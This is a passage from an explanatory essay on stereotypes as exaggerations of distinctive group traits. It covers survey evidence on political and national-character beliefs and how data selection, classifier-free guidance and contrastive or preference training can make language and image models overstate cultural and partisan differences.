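believed difference = (1 + 2γ) × true difference

A regression can test this by estimating how beliefs about one side vary with both sides' true averages. On the moral questions, with conservatives' true average held fixed, people's estimate of it was 0.35 points lower for each additional point in liberals' true average. In the reverse case, their estimate of liberals' average was 0.21 points lower for each additional point in conservatives' true average. In the election surveys, the corresponding drops were 0.86 and 0.19 points, though the second was not statistically significant. If people knew each group's true average, all four figures would be zero.

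The coefficients' signs fit the model better than their sizes do. A group's own true average should have a coefficient of 1 + γ, but the estimates were 1.02 and 0.99 for the moral questions and 0.98 and 0.39 for the election surveys. At the middle of either scale, the published equations for the two sides together imply a believed difference of about 0.45 points even when the true averages are equal. The believed difference then grows only 1.2 to 1.3 times as fast as the true one, which corresponds to a γ between 0.10 and 0.15. Multiplying true differences by a constant therefore explains only the smaller part of the average exaggeration. People may also assume that liberals and conservatives disagree about whatever a survey asks.

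Bordalo and colleagues also tested the likelihood ratio directly. The more representative the conservative end of the scale was of conservatives, the further people's estimates of the conservative average shifted towards that end. Their estimates of the liberal average shifted the other way, though less reliably in the election surveys. The pattern remained after Bordalo and colleagues accounted for how common the extreme answers were.

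They also asked how much people would have to forget to hold the beliefs they do. Under one rule from the formal model, a person recalls only a group's most representative answers. The table gives the average squared error in predicting people's beliefs, so a lower number means a better fit.

| Beliefs about | If people know the truth | Best version of the rule | If people recall only the most representative answer |
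|---|---|---|---|
| Conservatives, moral questions | 0.48 | 0.27 (five of six answers) | 3.02 |
| Liberals, moral questions | 0.083 | 0.073 (five of six answers) | 2.47 |
| Conservatives, election surveys | 0.46 | 0.52 (six of seven answers) | 2.02 |
| Liberals, election surveys | 0.63 | 0.28 (five of seven answers) | 4.81 |

In two of the four cases, assuming that people ignore one or two of the least representative answers predicts their beliefs clearly better than the group's actual answers do. The improvement is negligible for liberals on the moral questions, and the actual answers predict best for conservatives in the election surveys. Assuming that people ignore the least common answers instead never beats the actual answers. Assuming that they remember only the most representative answer predicts beliefs very badly in all four cases. People therefore appear to neglect a political group's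 least distinctive opinions, which is a moderate distortion, rather than reduce the group to its most distinctive one.

Interviewers in the election surveys asked where the Democratic and Republican parties stood, not where their average supporter stood. The parties' leaders and platforms may be further apart than their voters, so someone who described the parties correctly could appear to exaggerate the differences between their supporters.

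Bordalo and colleagues reply that earlier researchers had used the answers in the same way. They add that comparisons between issues remain informative if party positions are an equally good substitute for voters' averages on most issues. This is a reasonable defence of the regressions, but not of the average excess of 0.59 points, which could still partly reflect real differences between parties and voters. The moral questions avoid the problem because they asked about a typical liberal or conservative. "Typical" could mean holding the most common opinion rather than the average one, but the most common opinion predicted people's answers poorly.

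Hostility to the other side does not explain the pattern well either, because people often exaggerated their own group's position too. On the moral questions, liberals overstated how conservative conservatives were by 0.71 points, and conservatives overstated their own conservatism by 0.35. In the election surveys, conservatives misjudged liberals by 0.78 points, and liberals misjudged their own side by 0.36. We would expect people to exaggerate both groups' positions if the cause is contrast.

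### Stereotypes that are accurate, and some with no basis

Politics may be an unusually favourable case for the model. Bordalo and colleagues acknowledge that research on other groups gives mixed results. Citing a review by the psychologist Lee Jussim and colleagues (2015), they report that many studies of race and gender found roughly accurate beliefs, while others found that people exaggerated or underestimated real differences. Some beliefs about racial groups' academic ability, income, poverty rates and births outside marriage were accurate, but other studies found that people exaggerated racial differences in poverty and personal attributes. The evidence of exaggeration is stronger for age and politics. The psychologist David Schneider concluded in 2004 that "some stereotypes held by some people for some groups are sometimes accurate".

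Stereotypes can be roughly accurate and still fit the model. When likelihood ratios are close to 1, as with elderly people in Florida, a moderate θ produces errors of only a few percentage points. Underestimates are harder to explain, because the model predicts that people exaggerate any real difference they notice. The strength of the effect may vary by subject, or something else may outweigh it.

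*National Character Does Not Reflect Mean Personality Trait Levels in 49 Cultures* (Terracciano, Abdel-Khalek and colleagues, 2005) compared beliefs about national character with two sets of personality assessments. To measure the beliefs, the researchers asked 3,989 people, mostly students, to describe a typical member of their own culture on 30 scales, such as anxious to calm. One set of assessments contained 25,732 people's descriptions of themselves, from 30 cultures, and the other contained 11,479 descriptions of individuals by people who knew them, from 47 cultures.

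The raters in each culture agreed with one another only modestly, but their averages were very consistent. Men and women gave nearly the same average ratings, and so did students at different universities in the same country. But the believed trait levels did not match the measured ones. Across all the traits and both sets of assessments, the median correlation between them was 0.04. Within individual cultures, the agreement between the believed and measured profiles ranged from −0.57 in England to 0.40 in Poland, with a median of zero.

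The believed differences were also larger. German-speaking Swiss rated their typical compatriot 28 points higher on conscientiousness than Indonesians rated theirs, while the largest difference between any two cultures in descriptions of actual individuals was 8 points. This comparison is only approximate, because the researchers standardised the two questionnaires separately. Even if the beliefs do overstate how much cultures differ, they follow the wrong pattern, so they are not caricatures, which exaggerate real differences.

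Critics have objected that the personality questionnaires may hide real differences between countries, because people may describe themselves by comparison with their neighbours. A punctual person in a very punctual country would then report being average. Terracciano and colleagues reply that the measured averages do vary systematically, and that self-descriptions agree with descriptions by others. Such comparisons therefore don't remove all the differences between countries, but they could still shrink them, since friends and relatives probably compare a person with the same neighbours. People in some cultures may also judge everyone more harshly. To test this, the researchers subtracted each person's rating of a typical American from their rating of a typical compatriot, and the results were essentially the same.

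Later work has mostly supported the original finding. *National character stereotypes mirror language use* (Snefjella, Schmidtke and Kuperman, 2018) reports that a study of 26 cultures found "only weak traces of accuracy". *Personality traits across countries* (Kajonius and Mac Giolla, 2017) concludes from an online survey of 130,602 people in 22 countries that personality differs little between countries, although people who answer such a survey in English may be more alike across countries than their compatriots are. A 2023 review, *Conceptual and methodological issues in the study of the personality-and-culture relationship*, gives the example of Italy. Both Italians and foreigners believe that southerners are warm and easy-going and northerners cold and organised, but ratings of actual individuals show no such difference.

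In the same line of research, gender stereotypes were more accurate than national ones. People around the world describe women as warmer and men as more assertive, and personality questionnaires find small differences in those directions. One possible reason is that nearly everyone knows many men and women, while few people know a representative sample of people from two nations. But personal experience may not be enough to make stereotypes accurate. In an earlier study that Terracciano and colleagues describe, people who had lived in both the United States and the Philippines largely agreed on how typical Americans and Filipinos differ, but their judgements did not match the differences in how Americans and Filipinos described themselves.

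The formal model starts from the true distribution of traits, which people may never have known in the case of national character. From the start, they may have learned only what sets a nation apart.

### Learning a group through what sets it apart

In *Memory for category information is idealized through contrast with competing options* (2010), Davis and Love changed only the answers people could choose from. This systematically distorted people's memory of energy sources, political groups and invented categories. Davis and Love suggest that people form categories by trying to reduce prediction errors. Their account explains why people sometimes consider an average member the most typical of a category and sometimes an extreme or ideal one.

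An invented example shows how such learning could favour exaggeration. Suppose someone has to sort two kinds of plant, which average 40 and 60 centimetres in height. Remembering the averages as 35 and 65 keeps the dividing line at 50 but makes the choice more decisive for most plants. This distortion does little harm while the person is only sorting, but it will lead them to give the wrong height if they are asked how tall one kind usually grows.

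This is probably the closest human counterpart to training a program to tell groups apart. Ordinary language model training differs because the model learns to predict the next token rather than to name the culture a text came from. The choice of training texts can still introduce contrast between cultures.

Snefjella and colleagues come close to testing that choice on people. They collected about 44 million public Twitter messages from people in Canada and the United States and looked for the words that each country used disproportionately often. Of about 2.8 million words, word pairs and symbols, 99.66% showed no reliable difference between the countries. That percentage counts each item once, however often it was used, and some of the distinctive words were very common. They then took the 120 most distinctive words for each country, leaving out place names and a few of the strongest taboo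 words. The Canadian list included "great", "thanks" and "hockey", and the American one "lol", "hate" and several swear words.

About 200 people read each list and judged the personality of someone who used those words much more often than others do. The instructions did not mention any country. Readers judged the person with the Canadian words to be calmer, more agreeable and more conscientious than the person with the American words. Across 30 traits, the differences between the two imagined people correlated at 0.85 with the differences between national stereotypes in Terracciano and colleagues' data, and at −0.04 with the differences between Canadians' and Americans' descriptions of themselves.

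Readers did not need to recognise the countries for this to happen. Of the 70 who guessed a nationality from the Canadian list, 41% said Canadian and 39% said American. Race could also have explained the result, because some of the American words are associated with Black speakers. Snefjella and colleagues therefore removed the most strongly associated of those words, added emojis, shuffled the order and repeated the test. They again reported a close resemblance to the stereotypes.

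The paper doesn't claim that language causes the stereotypes, since a country's traditions could shape both. No group of readers saw ordinary samples of each country's messages, so the study can't show how much of the effect came from selecting distinctive words. But it shows that words selected by frequency, with no reference to personality, can give readers a coherent picture of two nations that matches the stereotypes and not the measured traits.

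The distinctive words did reflect one difference found in surveys. The Canadian words were more positive on average, and in the World Values Survey 46% of Canadians described themselves as very happy, compared with 34% of Americans.

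## What selecting distinctive data does to the frequencies a model learns

Snefjella and colleagues picked words that distinguish Canada from the United States, and readers inferred national stereotypes from them. Developers sometimes select cultural knowledge for language models in a similar way. Whether this makes a model exaggerate depends largely on the data they start with.

### CANDLE, a ranked collection of cultural statements

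*Extracting Cultural Commonsense Knowledge at Scale* (Nguyen, Razniewski and colleagues, 2023) presents CANDLE, a system that gathers statements about countries, regions, religions and occupations from the web. CANDLE is meant to fix a weakness shown in the paper's opening example, where a chatbot based on GPT-3 talks fluently about dragons and espresso but doesn't account for the user being in China, where people view dragons positively and espresso is hard to find.

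CANDLE processes a cleaned web crawl of 365 million English articles in six steps. The numbers are for statements about food in 196 countries.

1. It finds sentences that name a country or its people, which leaves 300 million.
2. Hand-written rules keep general statements and discard personal ones. "Germans like their currywurst" passes, but a sentence about one person's trip to Germany to eat currywurst doesn't. This leaves 13 million.
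3. A language model judges whether each sentence is about food, and rejects sentences about unrelated topics such as politics or business. This leaves 769,000.
4. The system groups sentences with similar meanings into 42,000 clusters, and GPT-3 writes a summary of each.
5. It extracts the main terms of each cluster, such as the name of a dish.
6. It scores and ranks the clusters and removes noise and repetition, which leaves 8,800.

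CANDLE's ranking uses the average of four scores between 0 and 1. Frequency is the size of the cluster compared with others about the same country and topic. Specificity is the fraction of the summary's words that are nouns. Domain relevance is how confidently the language model in step 3 assigned the sentences to the topic. The fourth score, distinctiveness, is based on inverse document frequency, which search engines use to give rare words more weight. CANDLE hides the country's name, counts the statements about any country that resemble this one, and divides the total number of statements by that count. The score is the logarithm of the result, rescaled to the same range as the others.

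The three breakfasts show how this ranking works. Suppose they are the only statements ranked, the web mentions them in their true proportions, they score equally on specificity and relevance, and G is a tiny part of the world. If frequency and distinctiveness are each rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the everyday breakfast gets 1 for frequency and 0 for distinctiveness, while the emblematic dish gets 0 for frequency and 1 for distinctiveness. The two tie for first place, although seven times as many people in G eat the everyday breakfast.

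Nguyen and colleagues added distinctiveness to avoid statements such as "Chinese food is good" and "Firefighters work hard", which are very common on the web but of little use. They compared CANDLE with sentences generated by GPT-3. On a scale from 0 to 2, human raters gave CANDLE 0.89 for distinctiveness and GPT-3 0.73, while the two were almost equal in plausibility. For clothing in China, CANDLE's sentences describe red at weddings, white at funerals and the yellow that only the emperor could wear, while GPT-3's describe jeans, T-shirts and winter coats, which are a much better guess at what someone is wearing on an ordinary day.

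The raters also judged whether they had heard a statement before, but not how many people in the country do what it describes. Another test directly favoured recognisable statements. GPT-3 had to guess a country from five statements with the country's name removed, and was right 75% of the time with CANDLE's statements and 58% with statements it had generated itself. CANDLE's statements also raised GPT-3's score on a cultural quiz from 77% to 81%. A collection can therefore help a model answer questions about a culture even if it is a poor sample of life there.

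CANDLE's cap of 500 clusters per country and topic probably removes little, because the 8,800 food clusters average about 45 per country. Selection by distinctiveness is stronger when someone takes only the top of the ranking, as in the guessing game. A list also loses frequencies if it contains one sentence about each of the three breakfasts and a developer trains on every sentence once, because each breakfast then makes up a third of the data, however common it is.

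*Cultural Commonsense Knowledge for Intercultural Dialogues* (Nguyen, Razniewski and Weikum, 2024) describes MANGO, a later system by the same group, designed to elicit contrasts between cultures. It prompts GPT-3.5 with examples that pair two cultures' views of one thing, such as rice as a staple food in East Asia and a side dish in Europe. MANGO produced 167,000 statements, including one that tipping is uncommon in Japan. In both projects, the researchers gave a model statements as extra information but did not train it on them. The 2024 paper cites a system that does train on such collections, GD-COMET, which fine-tunes language models on cultural knowledge bases.

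### Weighting data by the likelihood ratio

Neither collection weights its statements by the likelihood ratio exactly, but the ratio shows most clearly when selection by distinctiveness helps and when it harms. Giving a training example a weight of 5 has the same effect on the loss as including five copies. With enough training, a sufficiently flexible model therefore learns

learned share = (share in the data × weight) ÷ (sum of share × weight over all traits)

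Suppose a developer has only data from the general population, where the three breakfasts have shares of 78%, 20% and 2%. Their likelihood ratios are about 0.9, 1 and 5. Multiplying each share by its ratio gives 70%, 20% and 10%, the shares in G. This always works because each ratio is the share in G divided by the share in the general population, so multiplying by the latter leaves the share in G. Statisticians call this importance weighting, a standard way to use one population's data to represent another's.

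If the developer already has a representative sample from G and applies the same weights, the calculation is the same as Bordalo and colleagues' stereotype formula with θ = 1. The model therefore learns the stereotype's shares of 47%, 15% and 38%.

The correct weight for any trait is its share in the target population divided by its share in the data at hand. In a representative sample from G, the correct weight is 1 for every breakfast. If half the data come from G and half from elsewhere, the emblematic dish makes up 6% of the data but 10% of breakfasts in G, so its correct weight is 10 ÷ 6, or about 1.7. A weight of 5 would raise its share to 26%.

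| Data | Selection | Learned shares: everyday / second / emblematic (%) |
|---|---|---|
| General population | None | 78 / 20 / 2 |
| General population | Weighted by likelihood ratio | 70 / 20 / 10 |
| Half G, half elsewhere | None | 74 / 20 / 6 |
| Half G, half elsewhere | Weighted by likelihood ratio | 57 / 17 / 26 |
| G | None | 70 / 20 / 10 |
| G | Weighted by likelihood ratio | 47 / 15 / 38 |
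| General population | Top two by ratio | 0 / 91 / 9 |
| G | Top two by ratio | 0 / 67 / 33 |

A developer who keeps only the highest-ranked items follows a different rule, which matches the recall of top-ranked traits in the formal model. This cut-off does harm even with general data because it deletes the breakfast that most people in G eat, but weighting by the ratio does harm only when the data already reflect the culture to some degree.

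Data about a culture usually overrepresent its distinctive traits even before anyone selects for them. A web page about food in country G that mentions G by name is more likely to describe the country's emblematic dish than a random page about food. Ranking such pages by how well they distinguish G from other countries selects for distinctiveness a second time.

### Classifier-free guidance

Image generators provide a working example of a likelihood ratio applied to a model that has already learned the target. Many of them are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until a picture appears. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, introduced a way to make the picture fit a label, such as a dog breed, more closely. During training, they randomly hide the label so that the model learns to predict both with and without it. During generation,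 the model makes both predictions at every step. The method subtracts the unlabelled prediction from the labelled one and adds w times the difference to the labelled prediction, where w is the strength of the guidance.

The intended result is a distribution in which

guided share ∝ share given the label × (share given the label ÷ share without the label)^w

where ∝ means "proportional to". This is the power rule for human stereotypes, with w in place of θ and unlabelled pictures as the comparison group. The likeness is inferred here from the algebra and does not come from the research on guidance.

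Engineers often write the strength as a scale equal to 1 + θ. At 0 the model ignores the label and draws from the unlabelled distribution, at 1 it follows the label accurately, and above 1 it exaggerates the label. If the formula held exactly and unlabelled pictures showed breakfasts in the proportions found elsewhere, the emblematic dish would appear in 10% of pictures of breakfast in G at a scale of 1, 38% at 2 and 95% at 4. *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the default scale as 4 for the image generator FLUX.2 and 7 for Stable Diffusion 3.

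People use such high scales because the pictures look better. In practice, guidance follows the formula only approximately. *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector* (2024) shows that the method does not, in general, sample from the distribution the formula describes. The formula would have to hold at every noise level, but sharpening a distribution before adding noise gives a different result from sharpening it afterward. Zhao and Schwing (2025), in *Studying Classifier(-Free) Guidance From a Classifier-Centric Perspective*, call the belief that guidance samples from such a distribution a popular misconception. In their experiments, guidance pushes the sampling process away from the boundaries between classes, where examples are hard to tell apart.

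Other research further weakens the match with stereotyping. *Analytic Distribution of Classifier-Free Guidance for Schedule Design* (2026) cites a proof by Lehman Pavasovic and colleagues that guided sampling recovers the true distribution for a label when the data have infinitely many dimensions. *Guidance as Variance Matching* (2026) found that neither of two common explanations of guidance fully fits the evidence. In the range of noise where guidance helps, the model's predictions with and without the label differ mostly because of the model's own errors rather than the label. So some of the improvement in the pictures may have little to do with exaggerating what is distinctive.

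The formula does hold exactly when the text is a single token, such as a one-word name for a breakfast, and the model has no errors. He, Rojas and Tao (2025) show this in *What Exactly Does Guidance Do in Masked Discrete Diffusion Models* for models that fill in hidden tokens. As the guidance strength grows, all the probability moves to tokens that occur only in the chosen class, and these keep their true proportions to one another, like the traits in the recall rule. With two tokens the formula fails, although guidance still favours what is specific to the class over what it shares with others.

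*Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance* (Sanchez, Fan and colleagues, 2023) applied the same idea to ordinary language models. The method compares the model's predictions for the next token with and without the prompt, and exaggerates the difference. At a scale of 1.5, used in many of the tests, guidance improved most benchmark scores and made the models' choices less varied. If the model is accurate and the breakfast is a single word, that scale corresponds to θ = 0.5. The emblematic dish's share would then rise from 10% to 21% if the comparison prompt asked about breakfast without naming G.

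Guidance can also reduce variety within a class. *Theoretical Insights for Diffusion Guidance* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proved that, for data made up of bell-shaped clusters, guidance makes the chosen class easier to recognise and the results less diverse under certain conditions. The power rule left the width of the curves unchanged in the SAT example, where it compared men only with women. Guidance compares the chosen class with unlabelled pictures that include that class, so the likelihood ratio levels off far from the other classes, and the guided curve narrows as well as shifting.

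Including the class in its own comparison group also limits the exaggeration. If G supplied half of all unlabelled pictures, the emblematic dish would appear in 6% of them, and its ratio would be 1.7 instead of 5. With θ = 1, its share would rise to 16% instead of 38%. A culture that makes up little of the training data is therefore more susceptible to this exaggeration than one that dominates it.

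Kim and colleagues had image generators draw people in 33 occupations at several guidance scales and counted the women. In FLUX.2, the share of women in an occupation varied by an average of 15.9 percentage points between scales. Guidance usually increased the share of whichever gender is the real-world majority in that occupation. This is consistent with guidance exaggerating distinctive traits, because when there are only two alternatives and the comparison group is split roughly evenly, the majority is also the more distinctive of the two.

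The comparison group in this experiment had slightly more women than men, because the models tend to draw more women when given no prompt. This imbalance helps to tell the two explanations apart. If guidance favoured majorities, the share of women that it leaves unchanged would be 50%. In FLUX.2 it was 63%, so stronger guidance would tend to reduce the share of women in an occupation that had 55% women at a low guidance scale. When Kim and colleagues shifted only the comparison group towards men, the unchanged share fell to 50% in FLUX.2 and from 61% to 52% in Stable Diffusion 3. Bordalo and colleagues' T-shirt experiment similarly changed people's beliefs by altering only the comparison group.

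### Training that contrasts classes

Guidance exaggerates during generation and leaves the model unchanged. *MCLR* (Li, Jia and colleagues, 2026) builds the contrast into training. It starts from evidence that image generators blur the classes they learn. When a model generates images of two classes from the same initial noise, the images often share a layout and lack the features that should distinguish them. Guidance may work partly by compensating for this blurring.

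Their method, whose name stands for maximum inter-class likelihood ratio, combines two aims. For a class c, it raises the probability that the model gives to examples of c. It also lowers the probability that the model, when asked for c, gives to examples drawn from all the classes. A number η (eta) sets the strength of this contrast. For a model trained from the start in this way, the best distribution is proportional to

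p(x|c) + η (p(x|c) − p(x))

where p(x|c) is the share of x in class c and p(x) is its share across all classes. To see why, count how often training rewards and penalises each breakfast. Examples from G count 1 + η times, and examples from everywhere count −η times. The emblematic dish therefore gets a net weight of (1 + η) × 10% − η × 2%, if G is a small part of the whole. The loss is lowest when the model's shares are proportional to these net weights, as long as none of them is negative.

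With η = 0.5, the result for G is 66%, 20% and 14%. Every difference between G and the rest of the world becomes one and a half times its true size. The formula takes the same form as the one for political beliefs in the previous section, with η in place of γ.

A negative net weight means that the contrast outweighs the evidence from the class itself. Li and colleagues show that the model then lowers the trait's probability to the smallest value it can give, practically zero. This happens to any trait whose likelihood ratio is below η ÷ (1 + η). At η = 1, if 3% of people in G and 8% of people elsewhere eat a certain breakfast, the model would almost never attribute it to people in G. Strong contrast can therefore make the model's picture of a group more uniform by removing traits that are rarer in it than elsewhere, even if thousands of its members have them.

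Contrast has a different effect on a model that starts out blurred. Li and colleagues consider a model whose distribution for each class is a mixture of the truth and the average of all classes:

blurred share = (1 − η) × true share in the class + η × share across all classes

For this case they prove that fine-tuning with the same η restores the true frequencies. With η = 0.5, the blurred model gives the emblematic dish 6%, halfway between 10% and 2%. Fine-tuning adds η times the true difference of 8 points, or 4 points, which brings the share to the correct 10%. The same fine-tuning moves an accurate model from 10% to 14%, so it exaggerates how common the dish is.

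If λ (lambda) is the amount of blurring and η is the strength of the contrast, the between-group ratio after training is 1 − λ + η. The model exaggerates whenever η is larger than λ, so a developer needs to measure the blurring before choosing a strength. If simple blurring explained the ratios of about 0.45 that Eriksson and colleagues found in recent models, correcting it would take a contrast of about 0.55. But the models also got part of the pattern wrong, which this calculation doesn't account for.

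A related kind of training has the power rule as its best solution. Direct preference optimisation, a common way to adjust language models, trains a model on pairs of answers to favour the better one. Li and colleagues adapted this to classes by treating an example of the requested class as the preferred answer and an example of a random class as the rejected one. To choose correctly, the model has to learn the likelihood ratio, which is how much more typical each example is of the requested class than of the others. The best solution multiplies the starting model's shares by this ratio raised to the power 1/β, where β (beta) controls how closely the model stays to its starting point. *Toward Guidance-Free AR Visual Generation via Condition Contrastive Alignment* (2024) fine-tunes image generators towards a formula of the same form, so that they no longer need guidance.

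With β = 1, this is the same as the earlier calculation for weighted data, but with a model's shares in place of the data's. The next table compares it with MCLR at η = 0.5.

| Starting model | Emblematic dish at the start | After MCLR | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats G like everywhere else | 2% | 6% | 10% |
| Blurs G halfway | 6% | 10% | 26% |
| Is accurate | 10% | 14% | 38% |

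Preference training corrects the model that knows nothing specific about G, and MCLR at this strength corrects the half-blurred one, but both make the accurate model exaggerate. MCLR can raise an accurate model's share by a factor of at most 1 + η, while preference training multiplies it by a power of the ratio, which has no such limit. Li and colleagues warn that the ratio becomes extreme when a trait is almost absent from the whole population, which they say happens naturally with small classes. A small culture with a dish that nobody else eats would be such a case.

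In Li and colleagues' image experiments, MCLR improved the main quality score of every model they report. But in three of the models, the results at the best point in training covered less of the variety in real photographs. Recall, which measures this coverage, fell from about 0.61 to 0.50 in two diffusion models and from 0.62 to 0.40 in a model that predicts image tokens one group after another. Further training reduced variety more, until overall quality fell too. If blurring had been the only problem and the strength had been right, coverage should not have fallen below that of the starting model. They acknowledge that the errors of real models are probably more complex than their mixture.

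### Choosing questions and choosing answers

These calculations all select among answers to one question, what someone ate for breakfast. A developer can instead select the questions. CultureSPA, for example, selects questions on which a model's answers change when the prompt names a culture. If the answers to each selected question keep their true proportions, a model still minimizes its loss by matching those proportions. For example, if breakfast is selected because it differs between cultures, and the dishes make up 70%, 20% and 10% of the answers, the loss is lowest when the model gives the emblematic dish a probability of 10%.

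Selection of this kind can still distort a model's predictions about questions outside its training data. Suppose people in G and elsewhere differ by 20 percentage points on 10 questions out of 100, and by 1 point on the other 90. The average difference is 2.9 points, but it is 20 points in training data limited to the first 10 questions. A model that generalises from those data may predict large differences on every question. People seemed to make a similar assumption about liberals and conservatives.

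Small surveys add another source of exaggeration. If 100 people from each of two cultures answer a question, and half of each population would say yes, chance alone produces a gap of more than 14 points about one time in twenty. Someone who searches hundreds of questions for large gaps will find many that are due to chance. The true proportions on the selected questions are then closer together than the proportions in the data, so even a model that learned the data's proportions exactly would overstate the differences.

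### Base rates from earlier training

Before fine-tuning, a model has already seen a great deal of text, some of which describes ordinary life in G, and a short round of fine-tuning may move its frequencies only part of the way towards those in the selected data. If an accurate model starts at 10% and moves a quarter of the distance towards the selected data's 38%, it ends up at 17%.

Partial movement can even help a model that underestimated the dish. A model that starts at 2% reaches the correct figure after covering 22% of the distance to 38%, and exaggerates only if training continues. A test of selected data should therefore measure the shares several times during training, because a single measurement at the end could miss both the improvement and the overshoot.

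Earlier training offers limited protection, though. The loss depends only on the new data, so enough training on selected text will replace the old frequencies wherever the model treats the new text as relevant. Methods that hold a model near its starting point preserve some of its knowledge, but this isn't enough to prevent exaggeration. In preference training, for example, the solution still multiplies the starting model's accurate base rates by the likelihood ratio.

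### What people leave out of text

Even a random sample of everything written in G may overrepresent the emblematic dish, because people seldom write down what they take for granted. Researchers call this mismatch between text and the world reporting bias. Suppose people are five times as likely to mention a breakfast of the emblematic dish as any other breakfast. The three breakfasts then appear in the text in the proportions 70 to 20 to 50, which gives the emblematic dish a share of 36%. Without any selection, the dish therefore has almost the same share as the 38% produced by weighting by the likelihood ratio.

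If writers elsewhere have the same habit, the dish makes up about 9% of mentions there. Weighting the general population's text correctly then gives 36%, the dish's share in G's text, rather than 10%, its share of what G eats. Weighting G's own text by the ratio raises the share to 75%. Selection can thus add to an exaggeration already in the text, and even perfect selection can't remove it. Removing it requires information from outside the text, such as a survey of what people eat.

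Nguyen and colleagues, who designed CANDLE, note that ranking statements by frequency alone may lead to reporting bias, and the distinctiveness score is part of their solution. The score lowers the rank of stock phrases that writers repeat about every country. But it can't recover a breakfast that nobody mentions, and it further raises the rank of a dish that writers already mention too often.

Reporting bias also makes it harder to find the cause of an exaggeration. In *How I Met Your Bias*, Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025) point out that "bias amplification" has to be measured against a baseline. An earlier study compared images generated by Stable Diffusion with real-world statistics. That comparison can show a stereotype, but not whether the model amplified a bias in its training data or only reproduced it. Another study compared the output with the training data and found that the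 model seemed to amplify gender differences. Much of that effect disappeared once the researchers accounted for the training captions being more detailed than the test prompts.

Roos and colleagues also varied the picture-generation settings while keeping the trained model fixed, and found that the settings alone could raise or lower bias. To test the effect of selection on breakfasts in G, researchers would need to know the dish's share of the breakfasts people eat, of those described in all the available text, and of those described in the selected text. They would also have to generate every answer with the same settings. Otherwise, if a model gives the dish a 38% share, that figure could come from selection, from what writers tend to describe, or from the generation settings.

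### Data labelled as differences

A language model learns what follows each context, so it could in principle learn separate frequencies for lists of differences and for ordinary text. Suppose half of the training texts about G are ordinary diaries, in which the emblematic dish makes up 10% of breakfasts, and the other half are lists of what makes G special, in which it makes up 38%. If nothing distinguishes the two kinds of text, the model minimizes its loss by predicting 24% for both. If each list has a heading that identifies it as one, the model can learn 38% for the lists and 10% for the diaries.

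MANGO's raw output contains some of this information because it compares cultures, as in the statement that Western countries regard chopsticks as exotic. CANDLE's final statements are labeled with a country and a topic, but nothing in the sentence about red wedding dresses shows a model that a distinctiveness score helped select it. A developer could easily add a label for this.

Whether the label would help depends on which kind of text a model draws on when asked to write as a person from G. That prompt doesn't exactly resemble either a diary or a list of national peculiarities. If the model was trained on few diaries from G and thousands of lists, it may draw on the lists despite their headings. The arithmetic can't settle this. One test would be to fine-tune two copies of a model on the same distinctive statements, one with the label and one without, and then ask both to describe an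 ordinary breakfast as a person from G.

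## Language models asked to estimate survey answers

The most direct way to check a model for exaggeration is to ask it for a number that a survey has already measured. Asking a model to describe a group from outside gives very different results from asking it to answer as a member. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (Gong, Sanders and Schneier, 2026) compared the two methods using GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, and 84 questions about American policy. The study divided Americans into 20 groups by race, gender and ideology. For each group, the model answered each question 20 times as a member and separately estimated what share of the group would choose each answer. The estimates were closer to the group's real average than the role-played answers in 73% of cases. They slightly overstated the variety of opinion within groups, while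 the role-played answers were far too uniform.

When asked for numerical estimates, models place American political parties too far apart in one study and societies too close together in another.

### Political parties

In *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models Through Representative Heuristics*, Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025) applied Bordalo and colleagues' equations to six language models. They had each model place both parties 20 times on each of ten issues from the American National Election Survey. They then compared these placements with the average positions of people who identified as Democrats or Republicans.

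On the health insurance scale, 1 stands for a government plan and 7 for private insurance. Democrats put themselves at 3.1 on average and Republicans at 4.9. People placed the two parties at 2.9 and 5.1. GPT-3.5 placed them at 2.3 and 6.9, a difference of 4.6 points compared with the real difference of 1.8.

The constant γ is zero when estimates are accurate and positive when they exaggerate. The table gives its average for each model and the standard deviation across topics. The moral questions come from a separate questionnaire on five concerns, including loyalty, authority and harm, which 266 Republicans and 450 Democrats answered.

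| Estimates by | Average γ, political issues | Average γ, moral questions | Standard deviation, political issues | Standard deviation, moral questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.44 | not available | 1.16 | not available |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.66 | 0.27 | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| Gemini Pro | 1.66 | 0.45 | 1.03 | 0.67 |
| GPT-4 | 0.89 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 1.13 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.86 | 0.02 | 1.74 | 0.54 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.76 | 0.90 | 1.75 | 0.51 |
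| Llama 3 8B | 0.59 | −0.33 | 2.19 | 2.18 |

The standard deviations are large partly because of how Jeoung and colleagues calculate γ. They divide the distance between the estimate for Republicans and Republicans' real average by the real gap between the parties, so a small gap produces a large γ. On women's rights, members of the two parties differed by only 0.27 points, and people placed the Republican Party 0.9 points too high, which gives a γ above 3. Without this topic, the human average falls from 0.44 to 0.13.

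Comparing models with people topic by topic is more reliable. GPT-4 had a higher γ than people on nine of the ten issues, all except women's rights. The comparison is fair in that both answered the same question about the parties.

Llama 3 8B is the exception on moral questions. It placed Republicans below their real average on authority, loyalty and purity, which Republicans tend to stress. Its negative γ doesn't prove that it made the parties too similar, because the calculation leaves out the estimates for Democrats, which were also mostly too low.

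Jeoung and colleagues also tested whether estimates move towards a party's most representative answers. In most models the estimates did so for both parties, but the effect again varied greatly between topics. The formal model predicts more distortion when a party's most representative answer differs from its most common one. Defence spending fits this prediction well. Republicans' most representative answer was 6 and their most common answer was 4, and four language models placed the party between 0.3 and 2.0 points above its members' average. On the scale from liberal to conservative, Republicans' most representative and most common answers were both 6, and the same models' errors ranged from −0.1 to 0.9 points. However, two topics are weak support for the prediction.

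### The size of the exaggeration

If a model misplaces both parties equally, the gap it estimates is 1 + 2γ times the real one. That ratio is 4.3 for GPT-3.5 and 1.9 for people. Both figures are too high because topics with tiny real gaps weigh so heavily in γ. Summed over all ten topics, the real gap between Democrats and Republicans is 10.7 points, compared with 15.2 in people's estimates and 34.1 in GPT-3.5's. By this measure, people's estimate is 1.4 times the real gap and GPT-3.5's is 3.2 times.

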